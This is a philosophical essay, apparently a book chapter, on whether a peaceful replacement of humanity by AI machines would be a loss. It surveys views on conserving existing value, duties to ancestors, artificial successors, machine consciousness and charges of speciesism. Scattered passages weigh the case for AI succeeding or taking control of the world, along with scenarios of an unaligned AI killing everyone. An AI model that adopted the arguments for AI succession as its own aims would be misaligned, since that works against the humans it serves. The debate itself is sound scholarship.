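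Shiller's welfare gap is probably too large for the bias to outweigh. In his worked example, a human planet has a total welfare of 50N and an artificial one has 270N. Humanity's particular value would have to exceed 220N to block the exchange, which is over four times the welfare of everyone alive. If that value were a fifth of their welfare, as in the theatre example, it would be only 10N.

Cohen's reason is much stronger against letting humanity die out than against handing over most of the planet. Keeping Shiller's token communities, with perhaps ten million people, would lower the total so little that a particular value of less than half of one per cent of humanity's present welfare would justify it. But such a small remnant could not keep up everything. Iceland has kept a literature alive with a few hundred thousand people, but ten million could hardly keep up the world's languages,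 which number about seven thousand.

Bader doubts that particular value can be an amount added to a thing's other value, because a replacement would acquire it too. Suppose every existing thing has particular value equal to a fifth of its other value. Before the theatre opens, it is worth 105, less than the 120 the town would give up. Once it opens, it gains another 21 and is worth 126. Adding the values this way oddly implies that the town should regret the plan beforehand and be glad of it afterwards.

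The bias could also protect mistakes. Suppose the town can replace its old theatre with one worth 115 or one worth 130, and only the second is good enough to justify demolition. If the town builds the first by mistake, the bias raises its value to 138 once it exists, so the better design no longer justifies replacing it. Anyone who accepted Cohen's reasoning would therefore have to be careful about handing the world to the first passable machines, because the same reasoning would then count against replacing them with better ones.

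Bader thinks it would be more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect, regardless of the total value. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism, which holds, roughly, that destroying a thing is bad for that thing, whereas failing to make a replacement is not bad for the replacement. This would explain why the old theatre has a claim that the architect's drawings lack.

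### The survival of humanity

Cohen wrote mostly about things that people might replace with better ones. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick, a philosopher then at Princeton, asks why humanity should survive at all. One answer is that people have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. Frick favours another, that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value.

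The two answers have different implications for how many people there should be. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive but need not think that each extra tiger improves the world. Similarly, Frick can hold that humanity should continue without holding that couples have a duty to have more happy children. Many people think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, a view the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality.

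Neutrality removes much of Shiller's advantage. His artificial planet was better partly because it held three times as many lives, and on this view the extra 2N lives are no improvement. He could still argue that if somebody is going to live on the planet, it is better for them to live well. That argument compares N lives at 50 with N lives at 90, which reduces the gap from 220N to 40N. Humanity's final value would be more likely to outweigh this smaller gap, though Frick gives no way to measure that value.

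Neutrality also creates a difficulty, which Broome calls greediness. If adding people is neutral, it may cancel out things that are plainly bad. Suppose a flood kills a thousand people but also leads to the birth of a million others. If their existence makes the world neither better nor worse, the deaths and births together may also make it neither better nor worse, even though a thousand people still died. The loss of humanity together with the creation of billions of happy machines might likewise count as neutral overall. Frick needs a form of neutrality that avoids this result.

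Frick's view faces a further problem if machines replace humanity peacefully. He thinks humanity has final value because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, and its sense of history. Shiller assumes that his machines would have these capacities too. If the capacities are what matters, the machines would have the same kind of value. Frick therefore needs something like Cohen's point that valuing a thing means valuing that particular thing, to explain why the machines could not take humanity's place. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, accordingly groups Frick and Cohen together as holding that people should conserve humanity itself.

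It is also unclear when humanity would count as having survived. In her paper *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes that Frick raises this question at the end of his article without settling it. She observes that people often talk about humanity as if it were "some corporate entity", separate from the humans who make it up. Humanity in that sense might survive gradual change, as a company can survive a complete change of staff, whereas humanity as a biological species would not.

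### Unfinished business and debts to the dead

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett shared Frick's doubts about any duty to create happy people, but gave a different reason for wanting humanity to continue. He wrote in a 1978 essay that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were unfinished. He regarded this as a personal preference that others did not have to share. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to show that others have a reason to share it.

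Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing something from the value of making progress towards its goal. Art has value that people can continue indefinitely, but no goal to progress towards. After visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that people had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science has a goal, a systematic understanding of nature, and people are closer to it than they were. If humanity died out now, the chance to reach that goal would be lost. Unlike Cohen's reasons for keeping what people already have, Knutzen's favour going further.

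Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes. The early runners share in the victory even though they die before the last runner crosses the line. He thinks the achievement would matter even if it made nobody's life go better. For example, it would be meaningful for people to find out how common intelligent life is in the universe, whether or not knowing made them happier.

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) replies that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, the reasons it gives differ substantially from Knutzen's. A painter's life can be full of meaning even though painting has no end point, so it is not obvious why a meaningful history should need one.

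Knutzen's argument also gives uncertain support to critics of machine rule. If machines could finish humanity's important work sooner, someone who only wanted it finished might hand it over to them. Knutzen writes of future human beings continuing the work, but he also says that it does not matter which people they are. A critic has to explain why it matters that they are people. Once the work is finished, whether by people or machines, this reason for keeping humanity going disappears. Knutzen accepts that his view cannot explain why extinction would be bad after that point, and offers it as only part of the explanation.

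Knutzen raises one worry that applies to machines without experience. Suppose people spread across a continent hold up lights that form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, and nobody ever sees it. He agrees that this would be pointless, but answers that science is different because people take part in it and find meaning in it. If the machines in the empty city felt nothing, their completed science might be as pointless as the lights.

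Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that we also have an obligation to the dead. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, he draws on the politician and writer Edmund Burke, who called society "a partnership in all science; a partnership in all art". Burke thought the partners must include the dead and the unborn as well as the living, because the partnership's aims take many generations to achieve. He was writing in 1790 against the French Revolution, and warned revolutionaries not to tear up institutions they had inherited. Ord argues from Burke's idea that a generation that let humanity perish would wrong its ancestors as well as its descendants, because it would betray its ancestors' hopes and fail to pass on what they had given it.

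Burke's partnership explains how the living could have a duty to earlier generations, which the other arguments leave out. Nobody owes David anything, and a relay team can give up without wronging anyone, but a person who accepts a gift on the understanding that she will pass it on has a duty to the giver. The living, however, never agreed to those terms. A woman who inherits her grandfather's farm may feel that she ought to keep it in the family, but few people would say she wrongs him by selling it.

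### The archive objection

Defenders of peaceful replacement can answer that machines would look after the inheritance better than people do. They could copy every manuscript, record every dialect and study Sophocles more carefully than any classicist. People have done poorly by comparison, keeping only seven complete plays of the more than a hundred that Sophocles wrote. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose that if humanity ever faced unavoidable extinction, artificial successors could preserve and pass on its value. They suggest that if the successors were not conscious, human knowledge might still survive as a gift to visiting aliens. They offer this as a fallback, since they think people should try to prevent extinction.

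The objection works for David. The statue would still be there, in better condition, so Cohen's complaint about destroying it would not apply. But much of what humanity has made consists of things people do. Even if a machine held a complete dictionary of a language and ten thousand hours of recordings, the language would be dead if nobody used it to tell a joke or hurry a child out of the door.

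Preserving an object does not necessarily preserve the practice of making it. Every twenty years, carpenters at Ise in Japan build a new copy of the main shrine next to the old one, which they then take down. The practice goes back some thirteen hundred years. A museum could save every beam of the present building, but the tradition would still end when the last carpenter who knew the work retired.

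A stored tradition also stops changing, whereas people who practise one keep changing it. A court's library contains every past judgment, but judges still have to decide what the law requires in a case nobody foresaw. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its essential character, but not to stay the same in every detail. If machines preserved its rooms and library exactly as they were after the last fellow died, it would no longer be a college.

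Keeping archives would therefore address only part of each argument. Frick would not count a perfect record of humanity as humanity, just as frozen tiger cells are not a living species. Knutzen's scientific project would stop if the machines only stored results, though it would continue if they did research. Ord's ancestors might be pleased that their books had survived, but Burke's partnership would have no living partners. A defender could reply that the machines could also perform the plays, argue about the law and rebuild the shrine. Whether they would then be carrying on human traditions or only imitating them depends on whether machines can be humanity's heirs.

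The distinction also matters in kind custody, where people are still alive to sing, pray and tell jokes. Some traditions, such as self-government, consist of exercising power, so people can't practise them without it. The council in the port city still meets, debates by the old rules and counts the votes, but its vote on the power stations decided nothing. On that question, the city has only the ceremony of self-government and the minutes of past meetings. People who went to prison for the right to vote wanted to affect what their governments did. Under revocable delegation, the council can still overrule the machines, so it keeps self-government alive even if it rarely does so.

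Gradual change is harder to judge. Cohen found the man with artificial parts ghastly, but Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's own view allows changes that respect what already exists. All Souls has installed plumbing and electricity and is still All Souls, whereas a glass tower in its main quad would be an intrusion. They add that average intelligence scores have risen over recent generations and violence has declined over the centuries, and nobody thinks these changes were disrespectful to human nature. A family that replaced its organs one by one but still spoke its language and told its old stories might preserve more of its inheritance than an unaltered family that had forgotten both.

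### Whether it matters when humanity ends

All these arguments assume that it is better for humanity to last longer. The British philosopher James Lenman doubts this. Handfield, in *A good exit*, explains that humanity cannot last for ever, because the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for life, so the choice is between earlier and later extinction. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, accepts that being the last generation would be a misfortune, which he compares to wanting children and finding that one cannot have them. But some generation will have to suffer it, and he says that from an impersonal standpoint it makes "no very obvious difference" when extinction happens.

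Handfield partly disagrees, arguing that delaying extinction spares the generation that would have been last. The later generation that suffers instead can't complain about the delay, because its members would not otherwise have existed. So there is always a reason to delay, though it is for the sake of the people alive at the time. Lenman's argument also has less force against Knutzen, since if humanity ends early, its goal is left unreached, whatever happens to the people pursuing it.

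Cohen's position is less clear. Bader explains that Cohen's bias covers future things as well as present ones, provided they will exist whatever people do. If a replacement is certain to come, the bias favours it as much as the thing it replaces, and so gives no special reason for regret. Sutton, who thinks succession is inevitable, could then accept everything Cohen says without changing his view. Bader adds that it is unclear whether Cohen would want people to delay a replacement they could not prevent. Most people would want to, just as they would object to breaking up Michelangelo's David now even though it will eventually crumble.

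Another doubt is whether extinction would wrong anyone. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably object to the principles that allow it. She concludes that people can object to extinction because it would bring suffering, early death or psychological trauma, but not because it would end civilisation. Peaceful replacement involves no suffering or early death, so by this standard it might wrong nobody. It could still be a great loss, because contractualism covers only what people owe one another, whereas Frick's claim is about what is worth preserving.

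### Cruelty, habit and sunk costs

Humanity's inheritance includes the slave trade and the death camps as well as the plays of Sophocles. People also kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. Bader asks what Cohen's bias toward existing good things implies about existing bad ones. If existing good things deserve extra protection, existing bad things might deserve extra hostility, and people would then have a reason to replace a bad thing with something slightly worse, only because the worse thing did not exist yet. If the bias applies only to good things, Cohen needs to explain why.

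Past cruelty does not in itself support replacing humanity, because ending humanity would do nothing for the dead. Knutzen makes a related point against Ord, who suggested that humanity should survive partly to right its past wrongs. Knutzen thinks injustice gives people reasons to make amends if humanity survives, but not a reason for it to survive. Future cruelty is a better argument for machine rule, especially if people show no sign of stopping. But machines able to replace humanity could presumably also stop it from torturing anyone. Since Cohen thought justice always overrides his bias, he could accept that intervention and still object to extinction.

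A sceptic might also suspect that these arguments merely express a dislike of change. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its old recipe with a sweeter one that had done well in blind tastings, and so many customers protested that the company brought the original back within three months. Economists usually consider this preference for whatever already exists irrational, and call it status quo bias. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that it is sometimes fully rational, because people can have good reason to favour existing things of value.

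We can check for prejudice by reversing the case. Suppose machines had lived on Earth for a hundred thousand years and built their own sciences, arts and institutions, and somebody proposed replacing them with slightly happier humans. Anyone who would approve of that but object to the reverse merely prefers humans. Cohen's argument passes this test because it would also count against replacing the machines. It therefore supports keeping humanity only because humanity was here first, and a few thousand years after a takeover it would be a reason to keep the machines.

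In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue that humanity would wrong its forebears if it chose to die out, because their sacrifices for posterity would become less worthwhile. One objection is that keeping civilisation going because earlier generations suffered for it could be like sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. The filmgoer is letting a sunk cost, money she cannot get back, decide how she spends her evening. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that the appeal to past sacrifice does not make this mistake. It involves a possible obligation to people who gave up their lives for others, and the filmgoer has no such obligation to her ticket.

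Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, state the principle more exactly. When someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, reasonably believing that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, those others wrong her if they fail to promote that good. The principle does not say how long they must keep promoting it. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, it would threaten his projects far more than Plato's, which have already had more than two thousand years of readers. A doctor who died testing a vaccine on herself hoped to save people from a disease, and by the time the last resident of the city dies at a hundred and twelve, that vaccine has protected everyone who ever needed it.

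## Whether machines could be humanity's heirs

If machines peacefully replaced humanity, they would come after us, but whether they would also be our heirs depends on what heirs must share with those who came before them: ancestry, values, an inner life or unfinished work. For example, a niece who takes over her uncle's bakery, keeps his recipes and invents a few of her own is his heir, but a phone shop that moves into the building after he dies is not.

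### Living for those who come after

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. A cancer researcher, for example, would have much less reason to go to work. Finding a cure might take decades, and even one found tomorrow would not help patients for long. Yet the same researcher works happily today, knowing that she may die before anyone succeeds, because her work still has a point if other people outlive her.

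The asteroid also kills the reader's family and friends, which might explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore adds a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile but nobody dies early. James imagines a world of apathy and despair, where even books, food and wine give little pleasure. Scheffler does not insist on these details. He uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after one's own death, and his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and stop caring about them. He makes exceptions for some things, such as relief from severe pain and probably friendship.

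Peaceful replacement resembles the infertile world, except that machines take good care of the last people. Scheffler considers the objection that people would dread infertility only because nobody would look after them in old age. He replies that even if robots cared for the last generation, he would find it incredible that people could face the end of humanity as calmly as they face their own deaths. If he is right, the last residents of the city may be less content than the scenario assumes. But they have chosen to have few children, and for most of the decline the end is centuries away. Scheffler observes that the eventual end of the universe troubles hardly anyone, so people seem to need humanity to last long after them, but not forever.

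The philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubts that so much depends on posterity, since an artist can find great satisfaction in painting a picture that nobody will see for long. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death. Frankfurt might still find Scheffler's thesis interesting there, but he would probably not bother to write a response to it.

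Altshuler rejects a different part of Scheffler's case, the claim that people care more about unborn strangers than about their own survival. People have always known that they will die, and have chosen their projects accordingly. A fair comparison would be with immortals who suddenly learn that they are mortal, and their projects would probably collapse too. Altshuler thinks people value posterity because it lets something of themselves survive. If so, their successors must be able to recognise and use what people leave behind, and it is not obvious that only humans could.

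In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons that suddenly appeared as humans died out would be as good as human survival. He doubts it, though he thinks the species might provide "some consolation", depending on what it was like and how its history was related to ours. People like to think of the future as a party they had to leave early, and he doubts that the new species would give them that sense of belonging. His doubt has less force against machines that have lived alongside people for centuries. The machine at the last resident's bedside, for example, has known her since childhood and will remember her.

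### Danaher's artificial offspring

Danaher, who thinks people could find fulfilment in games once machines do their work, argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that machines could also be humanity's successors.

1. The existence of others after our deaths is an important source of meaning in our present lives.
2. People have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to preserve what gives their lives meaning.
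3. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide successors of the right kind.
4. People therefore have reason to create artificial offspring.

The first step is Scheffler's, except that Danaher replaces humans with human-like beings. Successors would have to perceive the world roughly as people do and care about similar things, such as knowledge, art and the relief of suffering. Danaher's model is Data, the android in *Star Trek* who builds himself a daughter. Danaher points out that the infertile world would distress even people with no personal connection to future generations, and infers that shared values and ways of life matter more than shared genes. The scenario suggests that people care about more than their own descendants, but it doesn't quite support his inference. No humans at all are born in it, so people might still care about the species.

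The third step relies on artificial offspring being hardier than people. They would not need air or water, and could last long enough to travel between stars, so they could outlive the Earth. This helps with the philosopher Mark Johnston's objection that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation draws meaning from the next and the scheme fails when there is no next generation. Hardier successors would at least postpone the failure. They could avoid it only if the universe lasts for ever, but Danaher just claims that they would do better than biological offspring.

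Danaher tests whether people could care about such successors by changing the doomsday scenario. The next generation now consists entirely of beings like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus will destroy them thirty days after the reader's death. He expects readers to feel similar despair. Even if they do, this does not show that artificial successors are as good as human ones. A widow whose only surviving relative is a nephew would be devastated to lose him, but she may still wish that her daughter had lived.

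Danaher does not want people to stop having children, and he leaves open whether other duties might outweigh the reason to create artificial offspring. He also says such offspring should have abilities within the human range or slightly beyond it, because drastically different minds might not care about human projects. The machines in peaceful replacement are far more capable than people, so they may not qualify as such offspring by his standard.

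### Machines that finish the work

Machines might take up human projects anyway. Whether this would satisfy Scheffler's conjecture depends on what each project needs from those who come later.

| Project | What it needs afterwards | Could machines alone provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer | Patients | No, because machines do not get cancer |
| A mathematical theory | Someone to complete it | Yes, at least the proofs |
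| A novel | Readers | Only if they can appreciate it |
| A village festival | People who celebrate it | Only if they care about it |

The cancer cure is awkward for Danaher, because the hardiness that makes artificial offspring attractive also makes human medicine useless to them. Whether the novel and the festival keep their value depends on what goes on inside the machines. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people in a doomed world believe that humanity will survive. He thinks they would not expect the drug to restore the value of their work, because they want actual successors and not just a belief in them. A novelist who wrote for machines, wrongly believing they could enjoy her books, would be in much the same position as someone who had taken the drug.

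### A fallback after catastrophe

Lavazza and Vilaça, who propose artificial successors as a last resort against extinction, model their design on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot companion to learn to impersonate her sick daughter in case the girl dies. In their version, people facing a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change, build humanoid robots to replace particular individuals. Each robot receives one person's main character traits and memories, with the memories stored as stories, images, sounds and smells. The builders try to leave out antisocial tendencies. Other robots are based on average human psychology.

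There would not be enough robots for everyone, so somebody would have to choose whom to copy. The candidates might be the young, the virtuous, or artists with rich inner lives. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world's cultures could agree in time, and suggest that people could vote to trust a machine-learning algorithm with the choice. But people would still have to train the algorithm towards some goal. Lavazza and Vilaça mention non-violence and concern for others, but someone who cared more about piety or courage would object to those goals.

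The robots would probably not be conscious as humans are. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that such robots would preserve only part of the value of the human world, but think they would still be worth building because they might behave morally and might one day restart conscious life from chemical components.

The philosopher Alexandre Erler doubts that much value would survive. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, he asks how many people would choose to live longer if they had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything they did. They might complete an ambitious novel, but neither they nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go, each making great advances in its own field with no conscious observer to notice. If he is right, the robots would be valuable mostly because they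 might restart life.

Erler also considers whether people should put this effort into preventing extinction instead, since an AI able to stop a hostile superintelligence from interfering with humanity's successors should also be able to protect humanity. But he accepts that not planning for the worst could be irresponsible, and he finds the proposal much stronger if the successors are conscious. If they also had enough psychological continuity with particular people, those people might survive as individuals even though humanity had died out, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction.

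### What critics want from a successor

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two futures in which AIs succeed humanity. In the first, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue about politics, and make art that people could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the second, an AI that wants only to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The second future could also begin peacefully, if the AI waited for the last human to die before starting.

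Alexander looks for several things that would make a successor more like the first kind:

- **Consciousness.** He thinks that erasing it from the universe for ever would be a loss, and perhaps a total one.
- **Separate individuals.** There are already millions of running copies of some AI models, but a group of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation.
- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** Even the paperclip maker would study physics, because that would help it make paperclips. Music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a machine optimised for a single goal might have no use for it.

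Friendship, debate and generosity all require at least two people, which is a reason to value separateness even though a single vast mind could be happy and wise. Curiosity is hard to judge from the outside, because a machine that studies the stars for their own sake might build the same telescope as one looking for raw materials.

Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors that did not take over by force, and peaceful replacement meets that condition by definition. He does not expect successors he would accept to appear by default, so his argument gives AI developers no reason to build whatever is easiest and treat it as humanity's heir.

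### An economy with nobody in it

A being is conscious if there is something it feels like to be that being. Bostrom gave the best-known picture of a world without consciousness in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of advanced AI. He imagined a society richer and more technologically advanced than any on Earth, full of intricate and intelligent systems, but with no being whose welfare mattered. He compared it to Disneyland without children. It might develop gradually, as competing minds handed more of their work to specialised programs that were more efficient but felt nothing. Economic statistics could keep improving throughout. If the machines in the empty city were like this, none of them would experience the symphony they played.

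Whether machines can be conscious is still disputed. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) contrasts substrate neutrality, the view that different kinds of things can be conscious whatever they are made of, with biological essentialism, the view that only living things can be.

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether a machine could be conscious. In April 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of two rival theories of human consciousness, published a test of both theories in the journal Nature. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, and the results challenged important predictions of both theories. Engineers therefore have no agreed theory they could use to check whether a machine is conscious.

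Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, studied whether language models can detect their own internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the activity pattern for a particular concept into a running model, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that the model has a limited and unreliable ability to monitor itself, but a machine might have that ability without feeling anything.

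Shiller, whose case for replacing humanity depends on machines having good lives, has since worked on this question too. In January 2026 he and his colleagues published *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, which weighs the evidence under a range of theories without choosing one. They concluded that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and that it was much stronger against simpler AI systems. More recent models may differ.

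Asking machines whether they have experiences doesn't help much, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. Danaher replies that people can't directly observe one another's experiences either and have to infer them from behaviour, so he thinks they should worry no more about artificial offspring lacking experience than about future humans lacking it. But people have more than behaviour to go on. A woman who sees her sister wince can be confident that her sister is in pain partly because they have similar brains.

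It could be terrible to believe wrongly that conscious AIs feel nothing, or that unfeeling ones are conscious. Fernandez and colleagues think the first mistake would be worse, since people might then make AIs suffer on a vast scale. But if machines peacefully replaced humanity, the second could be worse, because people would have given up the world to machines that felt nothing, leaving nobody who could regret it.

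### Fragile value and plastic plants

A conscious machine could still be a poor heir if it cared about the wrong things. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, and that leaving out just one could make the future almost worthless. For example, a mind with nearly every human value but no sense of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He thinks several omissions, though not all, would be this serious. He concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it have inherited human values in detail.

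People's values have changed a great deal without making the world worthless. This may be only weak evidence that value is sturdier than Yudkowsky thinks, because the changes so far have taken place among people who shared most of the values he worries about losing. A Roman who enjoyed watching gladiators die would find much of modern morality baffling, but he would also have been bored by endless repetition, loved his children and wanted real friends.

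Laine, the essayist who distinguishes giving up control from giving up experience, makes a related point with a parable. Someone walking in a forest meets a man who offers to replace it with a far "forestier" one, made of plastic plants and drones. The walker prefers real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind, help the air and give insects a home. The man answers that advanced plastic plants could have more of these qualities. He calls the walker's attachment to real forests backward, and unfair to future generations who could enjoy "infinitely plantier plants".

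Cohen would want to keep the old forest even if the new one were better. Laine doubts that anyone could know it was better, because people cannot list everything they value about a forest. A replacement that scores higher on every listed quality may lack something that nobody thought to list. Laine expects the problem to be worse with love, happiness or meaning, which are harder to describe than a forest.

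Some of Laine's readers were unconvinced. One replied that a plastic forest is obviously worse, but that the parable overlooks how a forest could be better. The reader imagined trees as tall as redwoods with natural handholds, peaches and walnuts to eat, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, bears that never attacked anyone, and no mosquitoes. Real forests are also less natural than they look. Loggers have cut down nearly all the old-growth redwoods on the west coast of the United States. In the east, a fungus has almost eliminated the American chestnut, and anyone who wants it back already agrees that people could improve a forest.

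The reply shows that a better forest is possible, but its author would not replace every forest on Earth with it, because variety has value too. If the new forest lacked something, people could find out what by comparing it with an old one. They could make the same kind of comparison if machine civilisations developed alongside humanity, but not if machines peacefully replaced it, because no humans would be left to make it.

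### Why complexity and entropy fail

Some people try to avoid an incomplete list by naming a single quantity that makes things valuable. Laine tests several such quantities by asking what kind of world would have the most of each.

One candidate is complexity. Mathematicians often measure the complexity of a text *x* by

*K*(*x*) = the length of the shortest computer program that prints *x*.

This is called Kolmogorov complexity. A million repetitions of the letter *a* have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A novel of the same length scores much higher, but a program can still use patterns of spelling and grammar to shorten it. A million random letters will almost certainly score highest, because the program has to contain more or less the whole text, so the best possible library by this measure would be full of random letters.

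Entropy, which Verdon's movement wants the universe to produce faster, is no better as a goal. It is greatest when matter and energy are spread as evenly as possible, as in a thin cloud of gas. Its opposite, sometimes called negentropy, is greatest in a frozen universe where nothing moves. Living things fall between these extremes, so a machine that maximized either quantity would eliminate them.

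An advocate could say that only the right kind of complexity counts. One defender of Faggella, for example, describes his ideal as life growing more complex while respecting people's individuality. This is much more attractive than random letters, but its appeal comes from the respect for individuals, which is a moral value rather than a physical quantity.

### Christiano's question

A machine successor might be worth having even if it did not share all of humanity's values. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, considers unaligned AIs, which do not want what their makers want. He calls such an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI.

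If extinction is worth 0 and a future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.

A good successor must therefore create a future worth more than 90. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, hardly any unaligned AI would come close. The threshold depends on humanity's chance of avoiding extinction. By the same reasoning, someone who put that chance at only 50% could accept a successor whose future was worth 51.

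Christiano distinguishes between whether an AI can suffer and whether its goals are good. An AI might be conscious, deserve kind treatment, and still want to fill the galaxy with paperclips. Another might feel nothing and yet create a world full of happy creatures, as Lavazza and Vilaça hope their robots could. Sympathy for a machine is therefore not enough reason to put it in charge. Christiano was very unsure which AIs would be good successors, and guessed that this was the most important question in moral philosophy at the time.

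### Chimps and llamas

Gradual change may seem to avoid the question, because people would never have to hand the world to a separate successor. Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who opposes replacing humanity mainly out of loyalty to her own kind, would accept very gradual improvement if each generation descended from the last and endorsed the change. She compares this to humans evolving from chimps. She thinks replacement by AI is more like chimps raising llamas for meat, and the llamas becoming clever and morally good, peacefully sterilising the chimps, and taking over the planet.

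Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, but humans did not descend from chimpanzees, which complicates the comparison. One line of that ancestor's descendants became human, while the other now lives in shrinking forests and in zoos that humans run. From the chimpanzees' point of view, humans are more like the llamas. People who refused to alter themselves during gradual change could end up in a similar position. Their altered cousins might look after them well, but they would still be in their cousins' custody.

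In Panickssery's analogy, the llamas also sterilise the chimps, which would not happen in a peaceful replacement. If the chimps instead enjoyed the llamas' company and had fewer young, the story would be less sinister, though many people would still say that the chimps' line had ended. But parents who adopt a daughter usually regard her as their heir because they brought her up, even though she has different ancestors. Panickssery's chimps raised the llamas as livestock, so her analogy is stronger against machines that people built as tools than against the mind-children that Moravec hoped for.

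Panickssery is unsure whether she would edit her own genes one at a time until she became her distant descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. But a series of endorsed steps could still lead to a result that the first generation would not have wanted. If each generation kept 99 per cent of the previous generation's values, 0.99ⁿ of the original values would remain after *n* generations, or about 90 per cent after ten, 37 per cent after a hundred and less than 1 per cent after five hundred. Nobody can really count values like this, and on Yudkowsky's view one bad change could matter more than a hundred harmless ones. Still, the descendant with no living cells might have no more in common with the woman with the artificial heart than a newly built machine would. The descendant does have one advantage over the machine, which is that at each step somebody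 who remembered the old way of life could compare it with the new one and perhaps turn back.

Alexander doubts that people will keep up with machines by merging with them. Surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to, and joining a brain to an AI would be far harder. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. If the same happens in other fields, people who change slowly enough to stay recognisably human will fall behind the machines, and their descendants will have to live with whatever successors humanity has built.

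## Loyalty to humankind and the charge of prejudice

People who do not want to leave the world to better successors are often accused of prejudice in favour of their own species. The best-known example is an argument about AI between Elon Musk and Larry Page, then the head of Google, at Musk's birthday party in California in July 2015. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), describes the quarrel, drawing on interviews with two of the guests. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines. He said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page eventually called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

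Accounts of the quarrel differ. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson places it at a birthday party two years earlier, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, titled after Musk's reply. In April 2026 Musk told a court that OpenAI existed because of the insult, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The story suited his case, since he had co-founded OpenAI and was now suing it, alleging that it had betrayed its mission to benefit all mankind.

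Page's insult does not quite fit his argument with Musk. Musk was afraid that machines would destroy humanity, and a person can oppose that without any special loyalty to humans. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, say that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors. They want humanity to build a superintelligence someday, but they oppose building one soon because they expect it to kill everyone and fill the galaxies with machinery that feels nothing. Much of their objection would disappear if the machines were kind, conscious and willing to live alongside other minds. Someone who would still object to leaving the world to such machines may be relying on loyalty to humankind, and would then need to answer Page's charge.

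### Equal interests

The word "speciesism" comes from the debate about animals. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who made it famous, argues roughly as follows.

1. Any being that can suffer or enjoy its life has interests.
2. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
3. A being's species does not change how much its interests matter, any more than a person's race or sex does.
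4. Giving an interest extra weight merely because it belongs to a human is therefore a prejudice.

Giving interests equal weight does not require identical treatment. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a vote does not wrong it, but it does have an interest in avoiding pain. The argument does not depend on what a being is made of, so it would also cover a machine that could suffer.

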